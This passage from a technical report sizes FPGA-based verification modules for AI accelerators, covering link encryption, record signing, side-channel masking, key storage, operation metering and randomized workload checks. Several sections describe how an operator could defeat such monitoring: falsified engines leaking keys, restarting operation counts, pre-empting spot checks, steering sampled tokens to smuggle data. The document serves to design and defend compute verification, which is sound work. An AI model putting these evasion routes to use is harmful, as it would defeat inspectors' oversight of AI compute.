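Xiphera offers a faster core, the *XIP1113E*, for links of up to 800 Gb/s. It processes at most 128 bytes per cycle, so it would have to run at 781 MHz to reach that rate. At 400 MHz it would reach 410 Gb/s, so a buyer would need to know what clock speed the core achieves on their chip.

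### Fixed engines and the number of chips

Some high-end FPGAs contain hard blocks for AES-GCM. AMD's *400G High-Speed Crypto Engine* (2026) describes one that encrypts at up to 400 Gb/s. A Versal Premium chip offers up to 1.6 Tb/s in total, which implies four engines. Intel's *Symmetric Cryptographic Accelerator Hard IP User Guide* (2025) describes two engines on each Agilex 7 chip, each with 200 Gb/s for encryption and decryption combined.

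Intel's guide also lists 260 Gb/s for the fastest speed grade, but the engine's interface is 512 bits wide and runs at 460 MHz, so it can carry at most 236 Gb/s. The slowest grade is rated at 190 Gb/s.

The fixed engine saves a lot of logic. Connecting Intel's engine takes 5,185 to 6,855 ALMs, or at most 34 ALMs per Gb/s, while the smaller soft core takes about 460 ALMs per Gb/s.

The next table compares fixed engines with soft logic. It counts both directions of each link, because an interlock encrypts outgoing data and decrypts incoming data. It uses AMD's 400 Gb/s as each engine's total for both directions. If each engine could handle 400 Gb/s each way, the AMD engine counts would halve. The soft-logic figures are based on a Versal Premium with 3.4 million LUTs, the maximum given in Tom's Hardware's *Xilinx Unveils 7nm Versal Premium*. If the designer can fill 70 percent of them, the chip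 holds 100 of the smaller cores, for about 5 Tb/s, or 10 of the larger ones, for 1.33 Tb/s.

| Attachment point | Rate (Tb/s) | Versal Premium, engines only | Agilex 7, engines only | Versal Premium, soft logic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of one Rubin | 153.6 | 96 | 384 | 31–116 |
| Memory of one H100, or NVLink of one Rubin | 24 | 15 | 60 | 5–19 |
| Host link of two Rubins | 14.4 | 9 | 36 | 3–11 |
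| NVLink of one H100 | 7.2 | 5 | 18 | 2–6 |
| All network traffic of one Rubin | 3.6 | 3 | 9 | 1–3 |
| One 800 Gb/s network card | 1.6 | 1 | 4 | 1–2 |
| Host bus of one H100, or boundary with five 100 Gb/s links | 1.0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A very large FPGA may be able to encrypt more traffic in soft logic than in its fixed engines, but the engines are still useful because they leave the logic free for other functions. Encrypting the traffic of one 800 Gb/s network card with the smaller soft cores would take about 760,000 LUTs. Adding cautious hashing in both directions would bring the total to 1.4 million, or 41 percent of the chip's LUTs. With fixed engines, the hashing would still take 19 percent, but the encryption would use almost no LUTs.

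Encrypting at NVLink rates would take five chips per Rubin accelerator even by the most favorable figure, not counting hashing. At the boundary, the module often doesn't need to encrypt, because the operator's servers already encrypt traffic to customers.

### Trusting a fixed engine

As with a fixed hash chip, inspectors can't read an encryption engine's circuit from the bitstream, and a saboteur at the factory knows in advance what the engine will do. Intel's engine has passed standard known-answer tests, but these can't rule out a hidden trigger.

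Random rechecking in soft logic works here too, because AES-GCM has only one correct output for a given key, nonce and message. One 50 Gb/s core could recheck about 3 percent of the traffic from engines with a combined throughput of 1.6 Tb/s, so it would have about a 96 percent chance of catching an engine that falsified 100 packets.

If the modules hash all the data before encryption and after decryption, inspectors can also compare the sender's hashes with the receiver's. This would expose every altered or inserted packet, though only afterwards.

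Neither check reliably detects key theft. An engine could leak a 256-bit key in a single packet, or through small variations in timing while producing correct output. Soft logic can remove the timing variations by releasing packets on a fixed schedule, but the random check would probably miss a single packet containing the key. Comparing hashes might reveal the altered packet, but by then the attacker would have the key.

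A fixed engine is therefore reasonable for bulk traffic where the main risk is that someone alters the data. The module should generate keys and nonces in soft logic. It should also use soft logic, with separate keys, for the messages where a single forgery matters most, such as operation counts. These messages are small enough for one soft core to handle. If the operator mainly fears that a rival state might steal its model, and that state helped build the FPGA, soft logic is safer for all traffic.

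Intel's engine also has fuses that can disable individual modes or the whole block, a feature meant for export controls. The bitstream should stop the link if the engine fails, so that blowing a fuse can't make the module send unencrypted data.

### Authenticating only part of the traffic

If a module can't encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest sending all packets unencrypted and authenticating a pseudo-random fraction of them. When two modules connect, they privately share a key and a random seed. The seed determines which packets get a real tag, for example by skipping a random number of packets between 0 and 2N, so that about one in N is authenticated. The other packets carry fake tags that look the same. The receiver checks only a random subset of the real tags, which reduces its work and makes it harder for an attacker with a spare module to learn which changes go unnoticed.

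Suppose one packet in 10 has a real tag and the receiver checks half of those. An attacker who alters one packet has a 5 percent chance of being caught, and one who alters 60 has about a 95 percent chance. Feeding an undeclared accelerator's results into a training run would require altering far more packets, so the receiver would almost certainly notice. Changing one operation count might require altering only one packet, so Petrie and Aarne would let modules mark such messages as high-priority and always authenticate them.

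The encryption hardware should run constantly, because changes in its power use could otherwise reveal which tags are real. Petrie and Aarne also propose that the module slow the link somewhat unpredictably after a failed check, instead of reacting at once. This would make it harder for an attacker to test which packets are safe to alter.

This scheme can't detect copying, such as an undeclared accelerator reading all the traffic or a thief collecting a model's weights as they pass. It also doesn't reduce the number of transceivers, because every packet still has to pass through the module. Tagging one packet in 10 cuts the cryptographic load for a Rubin's NVLink from 24 to 2.4 Tb/s. Two Versal Premium chips could handle that load with their fixed engines, but connecting all the lanes would still take four.

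## Sizing the signing

Anyone can compute a hash, so the module signs its records to stop an operator from swapping in the hash of a harmless file. The signing circuit receives only a short hash of the traffic, so signing takes the same time whether the hash covers a terabyte or an email. Its workload depends only on how many records the module signs.

### One signature per reporting interval

The boundary estimate was 200 million messages per second. If the module hashes each message and joins the hashes in a tree, one root covers everything sent in that second. The module adds the time and a serial number to the root, then signs once. To prove later that a message was among the 200 million, the operator supplies the message, 28 neighboring hashes (896 bytes) and the signature.

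The module therefore needs one signature per second, or one per minute if it reports every minute. A longer interval leaves more data unsigned if the power fails.

Signing smaller units requires more signatures per second. If an average answer has 500 tokens and uses its own connection, the site completes 400,000 connections per second and needs a signature for each. Signing every unit of 100 messages takes 2 million signatures per second, and signing every message takes 200 million. *gECC* (2025), a program for elliptic-curve signatures on GPUs, reached 14.1 million per second on an NVIDIA A100, so signing every message would take more than 14 of those GPUs.

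Signing every message would also produce far too much data. A signature in ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of a new standard described below, is 4,627 bytes. 200 million signatures per second would take up 7.4 Tb/s, 23 times as much as the messages.

An interlock should forward packets first and sign its records afterwards, because signing is too slow to do while the packets wait. According to *DSig* (2024), a paper on signatures in data centers, a modern processor takes 19 microseconds to sign a small message with a fast elliptic-curve scheme. That is about 25 times the 0.75 microseconds of delay an interlock may add between accelerators.

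### Elliptic-curve signatures

Most of the computation in an elliptic-curve signature is multiplying a fixed point on the curve by a secret number. The circuit goes through the number bit by bit, and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

*A High-Performance Curve25519 and Curve448 Unified Elliptic Curve Cryptography Accelerator* (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2025) describes a 28-nanometer ASIC that does this multiplication in 10.38 microseconds on Curve25519, the curve behind the Ed25519 signature scheme. The paper compares it with an FPGA design by Wu and colleagues that takes 14 microseconds. The ASIC is only 1.35 times as fast, but the two circuits are different, so this ratio doesn't measure the delay gap between FPGAs and ASICs. The FPGA's clock is twice as fast because the ASIC does more in each cycle. A complete Ed25519 signature also needs some hashing and a little more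 arithmetic, so it would take somewhat longer than these times on either chip.

Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-center chips, includes a complete signer for ECDSA, an older elliptic-curve scheme, using the larger curve P-384. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* gives 932,990 cycles per signature, or 428 signatures per second at 400 MHz. With a delay gap of 4.6, an FPGA version would produce about 93 per second, while the example needs only one.

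### Post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures, which matters if records must stay credible for decades. ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, is designed to resist such forgery. US rules require ML-DSA-87 for national security systems, with new purchases expected to comply from January 2027.

An ML-DSA signer hides its secret key s behind a random mask y and publishes z = y + c·s, where c comes from a hash of the message and other values. Some values of z would reveal information about s, so the signer discards them and tries again with a new mask. ML-DSA-87 takes 3.85 attempts on average, and about one signature in 100 takes 16 or more (Saarinen, 2025, *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*).

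*WEPWAWET-CORE* (El-Hadedy and Hwu, 2026) describes an ML-DSA signer for spacecraft, built on a small FPGA, and compares it with earlier designs, including those of Beckwith and colleagues and Land and colleagues. The comparison uses ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. The ML-DSA-87 row in the table comes from CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*, which describes Adams Bridge, Caliptra's ML-DSA accelerator.

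| Circuit | Chip | Clock (MHz) | Size | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve25519, main step only (Banerjee and Banerjee) | ASIC, 28 nm | 100 | 1.1 million gates | 96,000 |
| Curve25519, main step only (Wu) | FPGA | 204 | up to 21,600 LUTs, 128 multipliers | 71,000 |
| ECDSA P-384 (Caliptra) | ASIC | 400 | see below | 428 |
| ML-DSA-87, masked (Adams Bridge) | ASIC, 5 nm | 600 | about 3 million gates | 4,087 |
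| ML-DSA-44 (Beckwith) | FPGA | 256 | 53,907 LUTs | 8,500 |
| ML-DSA-44 (Land) | FPGA | 140 | 24,320 LUTs | 1,800 |
| ML-DSA-44 (El-Hadedy and Hwu) | FPGA | 300 | 44,859 LUTs | 152 |
| ML-DSA-44 (HORCRUX) | FPGA | 15 | 2,820 LUTs plus a small processor | 4 |

The FPGA rows already include the delay gap. Even HORCRUX, which leaves most of the work to software, signs four times as often as the example requires. Dividing Adams Bridge's rate by 6, the cautious gap for hashing, leaves about 680 signatures per second. The true figure could be much lower, because a 5-nanometer ASIC is faster than one from the FPGA's own generation. But *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection* describes running the accelerator on an FPGA at 10 MHz to measure its power use, and even that clock speed would allow 68 signatures per second.

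The next table shows how many cores each signing policy needs, using Wu's Curve25519 core and Beckwith's ML-DSA-44 core.

| What the module signs | Signatures per second | Curve25519 cores | LUTs | ML-DSA-44 cores | LUTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One root per second | 1 | 1 | 22,000 | 1 | 54,000 |
| Every connection | 400,000 | 6 | 130,000 | 47 | 2.5 million |
| Every 100 messages | 2 million | 28 | 605,000 | 234 | 12.6 million |
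| Every message | 200 million | 2,800 | 61 million | 23,400 | 1.26 billion |

If an agreement required every connection to be signed, an FPGA could do it with elliptic-curve signatures. With ML-DSA, the signing circuits would take up most of a Versal Premium FPGA that has 3.4 million LUTs.

### What masking costs

The operator has the module in its own building and controls its power supply. A chip draws power whenever a bit changes, so someone who measures the supply closely enough during signing may be able to work out the private key.

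The usual defense is masking. The circuit splits each secret bit a into two shares, a₀ and a₁, with a₀ chosen at random and a = a₀ ⊕ a₁. Either share alone is random, so measuring one gives nothing away. Flipping bits is cheap, because the circuit can handle each share separately. But to combine two secret bits, a and b, in an AND gate, it has to compute all four products of their shares and mix in a fresh random bit r:

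x₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ r ⊕ a₀b₁, and x₁ = a₁b₀ ⊕ r ⊕ a₁b₁

One AND gate has become four AND gates and four XOR gates. ML-DSA also mixes bit operations with ordinary arithmetic, which needs a different kind of share, and converting between the two kinds takes more logic.

In Adams Bridge, masking and related protections increase the logic area from 0.0146 to 0.0921 square millimeters, a factor of 6.3. The memory stays the same size, so the total area only triples, from 0.0366 to 0.114 square millimeters. Signing takes 38 percent more cycles.

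Saarinen puts the masked accelerator at about 335,000 LUTs on an FPGA. Dividing by 6.3, the masking overhead on an ASIC, gives 53,000 LUTs. That is close to the size of Beckwith's unmasked core, so the overhead seems to be similar on both kinds of chip. The masked accelerator would fill 64 percent of the KU15P, the mid-range FPGA from the hashing estimates. Signing runs only once a second, but it could therefore take up more of the chip than hashing all the boundary traffic, which takes 11 to 24 percent.

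Full masking would add even more overhead than this, because Adams Bridge masks only selected operations. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) explains that in one central calculation, Adams Bridge masks the first layer, then recombines the shares and relies on shuffling the order of operations in the remaining layers. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests with up to a million power measurements found no simple leakage in the critical parts, but this is weaker evidence about the parts left unmasked.

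Protecting elliptic curves requires much less overhead. Caliptra's signer adds a random multiple of the curve's order to the secret number, which leaves the result unchanged but lengthens the number from 384 to 576 bits. The multiplication therefore takes 50 percent longer, but the extra area is negligible. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut report that Adams Bridge takes 3.4 times the area of the P-384 engine. A newer version of CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* lists 0.1096 square millimeters for Adams Bridge, so the P-384 engine should take roughly 0.03.

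A designer who needs ML-DSA can give up the spare speed for a smaller circuit. Saarinen says other protected ML-DSA circuits are 10 to 30 percent of the size of Adams Bridge, which would make them about 34,000 to 100,000 LUTs.

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, runs ML-DSA as masked software with a small accelerator for the masking. lowRISC's *A side channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* gives about 800,000 cycles per signing attempt and 32 kilobytes of data memory. At four attempts per signature, a 10 MHz clock would allow about three signatures per second.

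OpenTitan is already in production, but lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) accelerator hardware extensions for post quantum cryptography* places the new post-quantum hardware in the second generation. A designer can try it on an FPGA first. OpenTitan's *FPGA Setup* explains how to build the design for the CW340 board, and CHIPS Alliance's *Working with an FPGA* covers building Caliptra for an FPGA.

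Signing less often also helps, because many power attacks need thousands of measurements or more. An attacker could collect a million measurements in 12 days at one signature per second, but would need 114 years at one per hour. Masking is still needed, because some attacks on ML-DSA can work with only one signature.

### Where the key is kept

An FPGA's openness makes it hard to store a private key. Both sides can read the bitstream, so it can't contain the key, and anything the soft logic generates is lost when the power goes off.

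El-Hadedy and Hwu accept this loss. Their FPGA generates a new key pair after each reset and releases only the public key. When the host computer tries to read the private key, it gets zeros. The ground station then signs a certificate that links the new public key to the spacecraft's name, and other spacecraft check the certificate before accepting messages. Two boards exchanged 3,575 signed messages this way and accepted all of them.

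This wouldn't be enough for a verification module. El-Hadedy and Hwu point out that whoever controls the host can replace the bitstream, and that the certificate doesn't prove the key came from a sealed FPGA. An operator could cut the power, load a bitstream that reveals its key, and ask for a new certificate.

The module therefore needs a permanent identity in hardware, either in a hard block of the FPGA or in a separate security chip. Caliptra, for example, derives its keys from secrets stored in fuses and keeps the keys in a vault, where the signing engine can use them without exposing them to software. To save space, the vault can store a 32-byte seed instead of the 4,896-byte ML-DSA-87 key. Recomputing the key for each signature takes 15,600 cycles, about a tenth of the signing time.

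Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposal recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra for its guarantee processor. Caliptra is a block for chip makers to build into their own products, so OpenTitan is the more obvious choice for a separate chip. That chip could hold the permanent key, check that the parties have approved the bitstream, and sign each new key the FPGA generates. It could also sign all the records, which would free up logic on the FPGA. However, inspectors would then have to trust another fixed chip, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the chip keeps its key secret.

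### Random numbers

A weak source of random numbers can reveal the key even if the rest of the module is perfect. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer picks a secret number k for each signature, derives r from it, and computes

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·d)

where h is the hash and d the private key. Anyone who learns a single k can rearrange this to get d = (s·k − h)/r. Caliptra avoids the risk by deriving k from the private key and the hash. ML-DSA has the same weakness, because anyone who learns the mask y can calculate s from z.

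The module still needs real randomness to create keys and masks. El-Hadedy and Hwu's randomness source takes only 112 LUTs. It combines nine rings of three inverters, whose timing drifts unpredictably, and condenses 1,024 raw bits into 256. They measured about 0.74 bits of randomness per raw bit, above the 0.5 they had assumed. But they haven't tested it across temperatures and supply voltages, and in a data center the operator controls both. Caliptra's generator needs an external noise source, so an FPGA copy of its design would need one too.

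### Key setup among many modules

Setting up encrypted links can require far more public-key operations than signing records. Suppose a site with 100,000 modules restarts, and every module must be able to connect to every other. Each module has to check 99,999 certificates. El-Hadedy and Hwu's core verifies a signature in 0.714 milliseconds, so it would finish these checks in 71 seconds. Caliptra's P-384 engine, slowed by a factor of 4.6, would take 23 minutes.

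The modules also have to exchange session keys. Adams Bridge includes ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for this, which takes 8,500 cycles to send a key and 12,100 to receive one. At 87 MHz, doing both for 100,000 partners would take about 24 seconds. Memory is a bigger problem, because the partners' ML-DSA-87 public keys take up 259 megabytes, more than twice the main on-chip memory of the very large VP1902.

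Few accelerators need that many partners. Petrie and Aarne's protocol sets up keys only between declared partners. In a rack of 72, each module has 71 partners and can check their certificates in about 50 milliseconds. For larger groups, the certifying body can put all the public keys in a hash tree and sign the root. Each module then verifies one signature and computes about 17 hashes per partner as needed.

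The inspectors' computers could easily check the records from such a site. *DSig* reports that checking an elliptic-curve signature takes 36 microseconds, so if 100,000 modules each sent one per second, checking them all would occupy about four processor cores. At the same rate, ML-DSA-87 signatures would take up 14.6 petabytes of storage a year. Reporting once a minute would cut that to about 0.24 petabytes.

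## Sizing the metering and workload checks

A signature proves which module produced a record, but not that the record's numbers are correct. Metering supplies those numbers. It needs very little logic, but getting readings that the operator can't falsify is hard. Workload checks repeat part of the accelerator's arithmetic, so they could fill almost any FPGA a designer would buy.

### The counters

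A counter on an FPGA takes about one LUT and one flip-flop per bit. At 400 MHz, it can add a new reading to its total every 2.5 nanoseconds.

Operation counters have to be wide. NVIDIA lists its Blackwell Ultra accelerator at 15 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so a 64-bit counter would overflow after about 20 minutes. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes, or 96 bits, which would last about 167,000 years. A bank of 100 such counters takes roughly 9,600 LUTs, or 1.8 percent of the mid-range KU15P. With an area gap of 35, an ASIC would save almost all of that area, but the saving is too small to affect the choice of chip.

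The delay gap matters even less, because many readings arrive infrequently. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes a meter, built into some Atos supercomputers, that measures a whole blade's power 1,000 times per second. An FPGA running at 400 MHz has 400,000 clock cycles between readings.

The totals also have to survive a power cut. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes monotonic counters among the components of such systems. A monotonic counter can only go up, so an operator can't restart it from a lower total. The module can keep these totals outside the FPGA's soft logic, for example in the security chip that holds its signing key.

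### Where the readings come from

NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic. Using these counters would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined operator, because firmware can access the counters and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

Meters built into the accelerator's logic would be harder to bypass. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block tracks an allowance that shrinks with every computation. Together the blocks would take up at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so logic size isn't the obstacle on an ASIC either.

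The obstacle to on-chip metering is that it still has to be developed. Ansari rates it "requires R&D", which means technology readiness level 2 or 3 on a scale that goes up to 9. Ansari also quotes Barnett and colleagues, who rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes exist. Another estimate Ansari cites is that development would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years, and that it would then take 4 years until enough of the new chips are in use.

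A module outside the accelerator can measure power instead. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that does this at high resolution, but they give no accuracy figures. They point out that power readings are hard to falsify without physically changing the hardware. But an operator who can open the server could route some of the current around the sensor, so the sensor belongs inside the secure enclosure.

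Power then has to be converted into operations. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes an attempt on a small NVIDIA computer board. The method subtracts the energy spent on other things and divides the rest by the energy per operation:

operations = (E − e·D − P·t) ÷ c

Here E is the measured energy above idle, D the amount of data moved to and from memory, e the energy per unit of data, P the overhead power, t the duration and c the energy per operation. The author fitted e, P and c to 14 small training runs with known operation counts, then estimated the counts for seven other runs. The author repeated this with 200 random splits of the runs. The average error was 4.5 percent, but in 59 percent of the splits at least one estimate was off by more than 10 percent.

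These conditions were easy, because every run used 32-bit numbers and nobody tried to fool the meter. On a Blackwell Ultra, the number format could cause a much larger error, because the chip performs three times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. If it draws about the same power in both cases, an estimate based on the wrong format will be off by about a factor of three.

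Rated power cannot replace calibration either. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server with eight H100s peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18 percent below its 10.2-kilowatt rating. An inspector who took the rating as full load would wrongly conclude that the server had spare capacity.

Power readings can also help identify the type of workload. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using power, network traffic and processor activity. These tests assumed a cooperative operator, and Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power alone. For now, power works best as a cross-check, since an operator who under-reports operations must also explain the extra electricity use.

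### Counting operations across accelerators

The separate counts that Petrie and Aarne propose to avoid double counting work as follows:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new session ID and sets its own count to zero.
3. When an accelerator sends data, its interlock puts a log of all the counts it knows in front of the data.
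4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For sources it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

In the earlier example, the first accelerator ends up with 2,000 operations recorded for itself and 1,000 for its partner, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

Each entry has a 16-byte ID and a 12-byte count, so a log for a million accelerators takes about 28 megabytes. This would fit in the on-chip memory of the very large VP1902 FPGA. However, the module shouldn't search the log by ID, because memories that find entries by content take more than 100 times as much area on an FPGA as on an ASIC. If the operator declares the accelerators in advance, each one can get a number that serves as its address in an ordinary memory. To merge logs as fast as an 800 Gb/s link delivers them, the module would have to compare nine entries per clock cycle, which would take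 roughly a thousand LUTs.

Petrie and Aarne consider a log of this size insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. That is reasonable for large transfers during training, but a model that runs on several accelerators also exchanges many small results. Sending 28 megabytes at 800 Gb/s takes 0.28 milliseconds, so with 200 exchanges per token, as in the earlier latency example, the logs would add 56 milliseconds to a token that otherwise takes 30. A log for the 72 accelerators in one rack is 2 kilobytes and takes 20 nanoseconds to send. Full logs should therefore accompany only large transfers. For smaller ones, Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate modules could summarize groups of accelerators.

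The sender may also perform more operations during a transfer, and these could affect the last data sent. The interlock therefore adds a margin to its count beforehand and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds that margin. A one-gigabyte transfer at 100 GB/s takes 10 milliseconds, in which a Blackwell Ultra could perform at most 1.5 × 10^14 operations. That is negligible against a limit of, say, 10^26. The margins don't build up from one transfer to the next, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding the counts.

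An operator could still try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model, bringing it back as outside data and restarting the operation count from zero. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect the incoming data and confirm its hash, or that the rules require the data to be several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.

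The log also omits work that produces no outgoing data. If an accelerator generates a thousand practice solutions to train another model and sends only the best ten, the log can omit any operations the accelerator performs afterward.

### The size of one streaming multiprocessor

For workload checks, Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck one streaming multiprocessor (SM), a unit repeated many times across an NVIDIA GPU. They say a Blackwell chip has 192 SMs, so the processor would need 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

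The figure of 192 SMs is NVIDIA's count for the GB202, a Blackwell chip that it uses in workstation graphics cards. The full design of the Blackwell Ultra data-center chip has 160, so one SM is 1/160 of the accelerator. This makes the target 20 percent higher than it would be with 192 SMs.

The table converts this into FPGA logic, assuming a 400 MHz clock and 70 percent of the LUTs in use. A multiplication and the addition that follows count as two operations.

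| | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Blackwell Ultra, trillion operations per second | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| One SM, trillion operations per second | 31 | 94 |
| Multiply-add circuits needed on the FPGA | 39,000 | 117,000 |
| LUTs available per circuit, Versal Premium with 3.4 million | 61 | 20 |
| LUTs available per circuit, VP1902 with 8.46 million | 152 | 51 |

The 4-bit format suits an FPGA well. Each number has a sign bit and three magnitude bits, so the magnitudes of two numbers fit the six inputs of a LUT. Their product has eight bits plus a sign and takes about nine LUTs, and adding it to a running sum takes roughly ten more. The Versal Premium could therefore just about match one SM, with almost no logic left over.

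With 8-bit numbers, the products vary far more in size, and the circuit has to shift each one into position before adding it. If that takes 100 to 200 LUTs per product, the same FPGA reaches only 30 to 60 percent of one SM's throughput. A large FPGA could realistically have ten thousand hard multipliers, which could add another quarter of an SM's throughput if each handled one product per cycle.

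The gap between FPGA and ASIC matters a great deal here because the accelerator does this work in 1/160 of its own silicon, while the module would need most of a large FPGA for every accelerator. Petrie and Aarne say that less computing power could also work, and the amount of data a module can read suggests that much less could be enough.

### Getting the data to the module

One SM's share of the Blackwell Ultra's memory bandwidth is 8 TB/s divided by 160, or 50 GB/s. The FPGA's own memory can easily match this, since one fast DDR5 channel supplies about as much, and FPGAs with stacked memory in the package reach several hundred gigabytes per second.

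Reading the data from the accelerator is harder. The Blackwell Ultra's PCIe connection carries 128 GB/s in each direction, so reading 50 GB/s would use 39 percent of its outgoing capacity. NVIDIA lets other devices read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, but Petrie and Aarne warn that the reads pass through several components, and a skilled operator might make one of them return false data. When they wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also blocked such reads.

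How much arithmetic the module needs depends on which results it checks. Suppose the accelerator multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers. To recompute one entry of the result, the module reads a row and a column, or 20,000 bytes, and performs 20,000 operations. At 50 GB/s it can check 2.5 million scattered entries per second with only 63 multiply-add circuits. Even at 150 LUTs each, these circuits take fewer than 10,000 LUTs.

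Checking a block of 1,000 by 1,000 neighboring entries makes better use of each byte. The module reads 20 megabytes and performs 20 billion operations, so 50 GB/s can supply more than one SM's worth of arithmetic. But an operator who falsifies results would probably falsify whole regions, so checking a million neighboring entries may reveal little more than checking one. Scattered entries are therefore better for most modules, and they need only about 1/600 of the arithmetic in the SM target.

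### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction p of the results is false. A randomly chosen result is correct with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss the false ones with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues get the 96 percent in the earlier example of 3,200 checks this way. With p = 0.001, the chance that every check misses is 0.999^3,200, or about 4 percent. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of at least one hit takes 3/p checks.

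The number of checks needed to detect a given rate of cheating doesn't depend on the total number of results. A data center with ten times as many accelerators therefore needs no more checks, although they cover a smaller fraction of its work. In the matrix example, a Blackwell Ultra produces 250 billion entries per second and the module checks one in 100,000. If one entry in a million is false, the module has a 92 percent chance of finding one within a second. A module a tenth as fast would need ten seconds for the same chance. The FPGA's slower arithmetic therefore only delays detection, as long as the cheating continues.

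This calculation relies on several conditions:

- The operator can't predict the choice. If it could, it would compute the chosen results correctly and falsify the rest. The module should draw its random numbers only after the results are final.
- The operator has already committed to the data. Otherwise it could replace a false result once it learned that the module was about to check it. A hash recorded beforehand prevents this.
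- All the work is in the pool. Random checks can't find a computation that the operator never declared.
- The check recognizes a false result. If it does so only half the time, p in the formula falls by half and the module needs twice as many checks.

The second condition is difficult to meet because the program may overwrite an operation's inputs in the accelerator's memory soon after the operation finishes. The matrix product in the example takes 0.4 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne note that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, but that waiting for every check would slow the accelerator. One compromise is to pause a small, unpredictable share of the operations just long enough for the module to copy what it needs.

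Checking scattered entries will usually miss a single false one, but Freivalds' method, from the 1970s, can detect it. To check whether A × B = C, the module picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so ten random columns catch the error with at least 99.9 percent probability.

The module has to read all three matrices, about 400 megabytes if the result uses 16-bit numbers. That takes 8 milliseconds at 50 GB/s, so the module could check about one product in 20. The method can also detect only errors large enough to distinguish from rounding in the accelerator's result.

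### What the checks have to be compared with

Correct arithmetic doesn't show that a job is permitted, because a forbidden model also needs correct matrix products. The module needs information about how each operation fits into the whole job. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare a compute graph, a record of all operations and the data that flows between them. A developer can declare the whole graph in advance, but this doesn't work well for models whose next step depends on the data. For those, the developer declares each operation as it happens.

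Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels (small GPU programs) per second and that each takes one kilobyte to describe. At 10 kilobytes per second, three months of records take up 78 gigabytes. Their kernel rate seems too low for a model that serves customers. If a token takes 30 milliseconds and involves 200 exchanges between accelerators, with at least one kernel before each exchange, the accelerator runs more than 6,600 kernels per second. Three months of records would then take up about 52 terabytes. The same sequence of kernels repeats for every token, so the module could store it once and then record only differences from it.

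Merging the records is also a problem. Even at Petrie and Aarne's lower rate, a million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes of records per second, which no single module could store. The modules would have to analyze the graph in parts and exchange summaries, as they do when counting operations.

### Why two correct answers can differ

The checks so far assume that the module can tell a correct result from a false one. Computers round after most floating-point additions, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

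Each entry in the matrix example is a sum of 10,000 products. The accelerator's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, add several products at a time with their own internal precision. The software may also split a long sum differently when its version changes or when it processes a different number of requests together. An FPGA that adds the products in order will therefore often get a slightly different answer.

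A designer who knows what the accelerator does internally can build an FPGA circuit that copies its rounding exactly, because soft logic can do arithmetic in any order and with any number of bits. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), which Cankaya and colleagues cite, models individual tensor cores. Someone would still have to extend such models to the other operations involved in running a language model and update them for each new accelerator.

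Alternatively, the FPGA can compute the sum with extra bits and accept any result within a certain margin. The margin has to be wide because the module makes many checks. If one correct result in 10,000 fell outside it, a module making 2.5 million checks per second would raise 250 false alarms per second. For matrix entries, a wide margin does little harm because substituting a different workload would change most of the numbers completely.

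Small differences matter more when an operator uses them to hide a message. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server picks one at random. An operator could steer these choices so that the tokens carry stolen data. To limit this, inspectors can require the operator to record the random seed, then rerun the model with that seed themselves. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, takes this approach and compares the operator's tokens with those predicted by a trusted copy of the model. Rounding can still occasionally change a token, so the comparison has to tolerate some mismatches.

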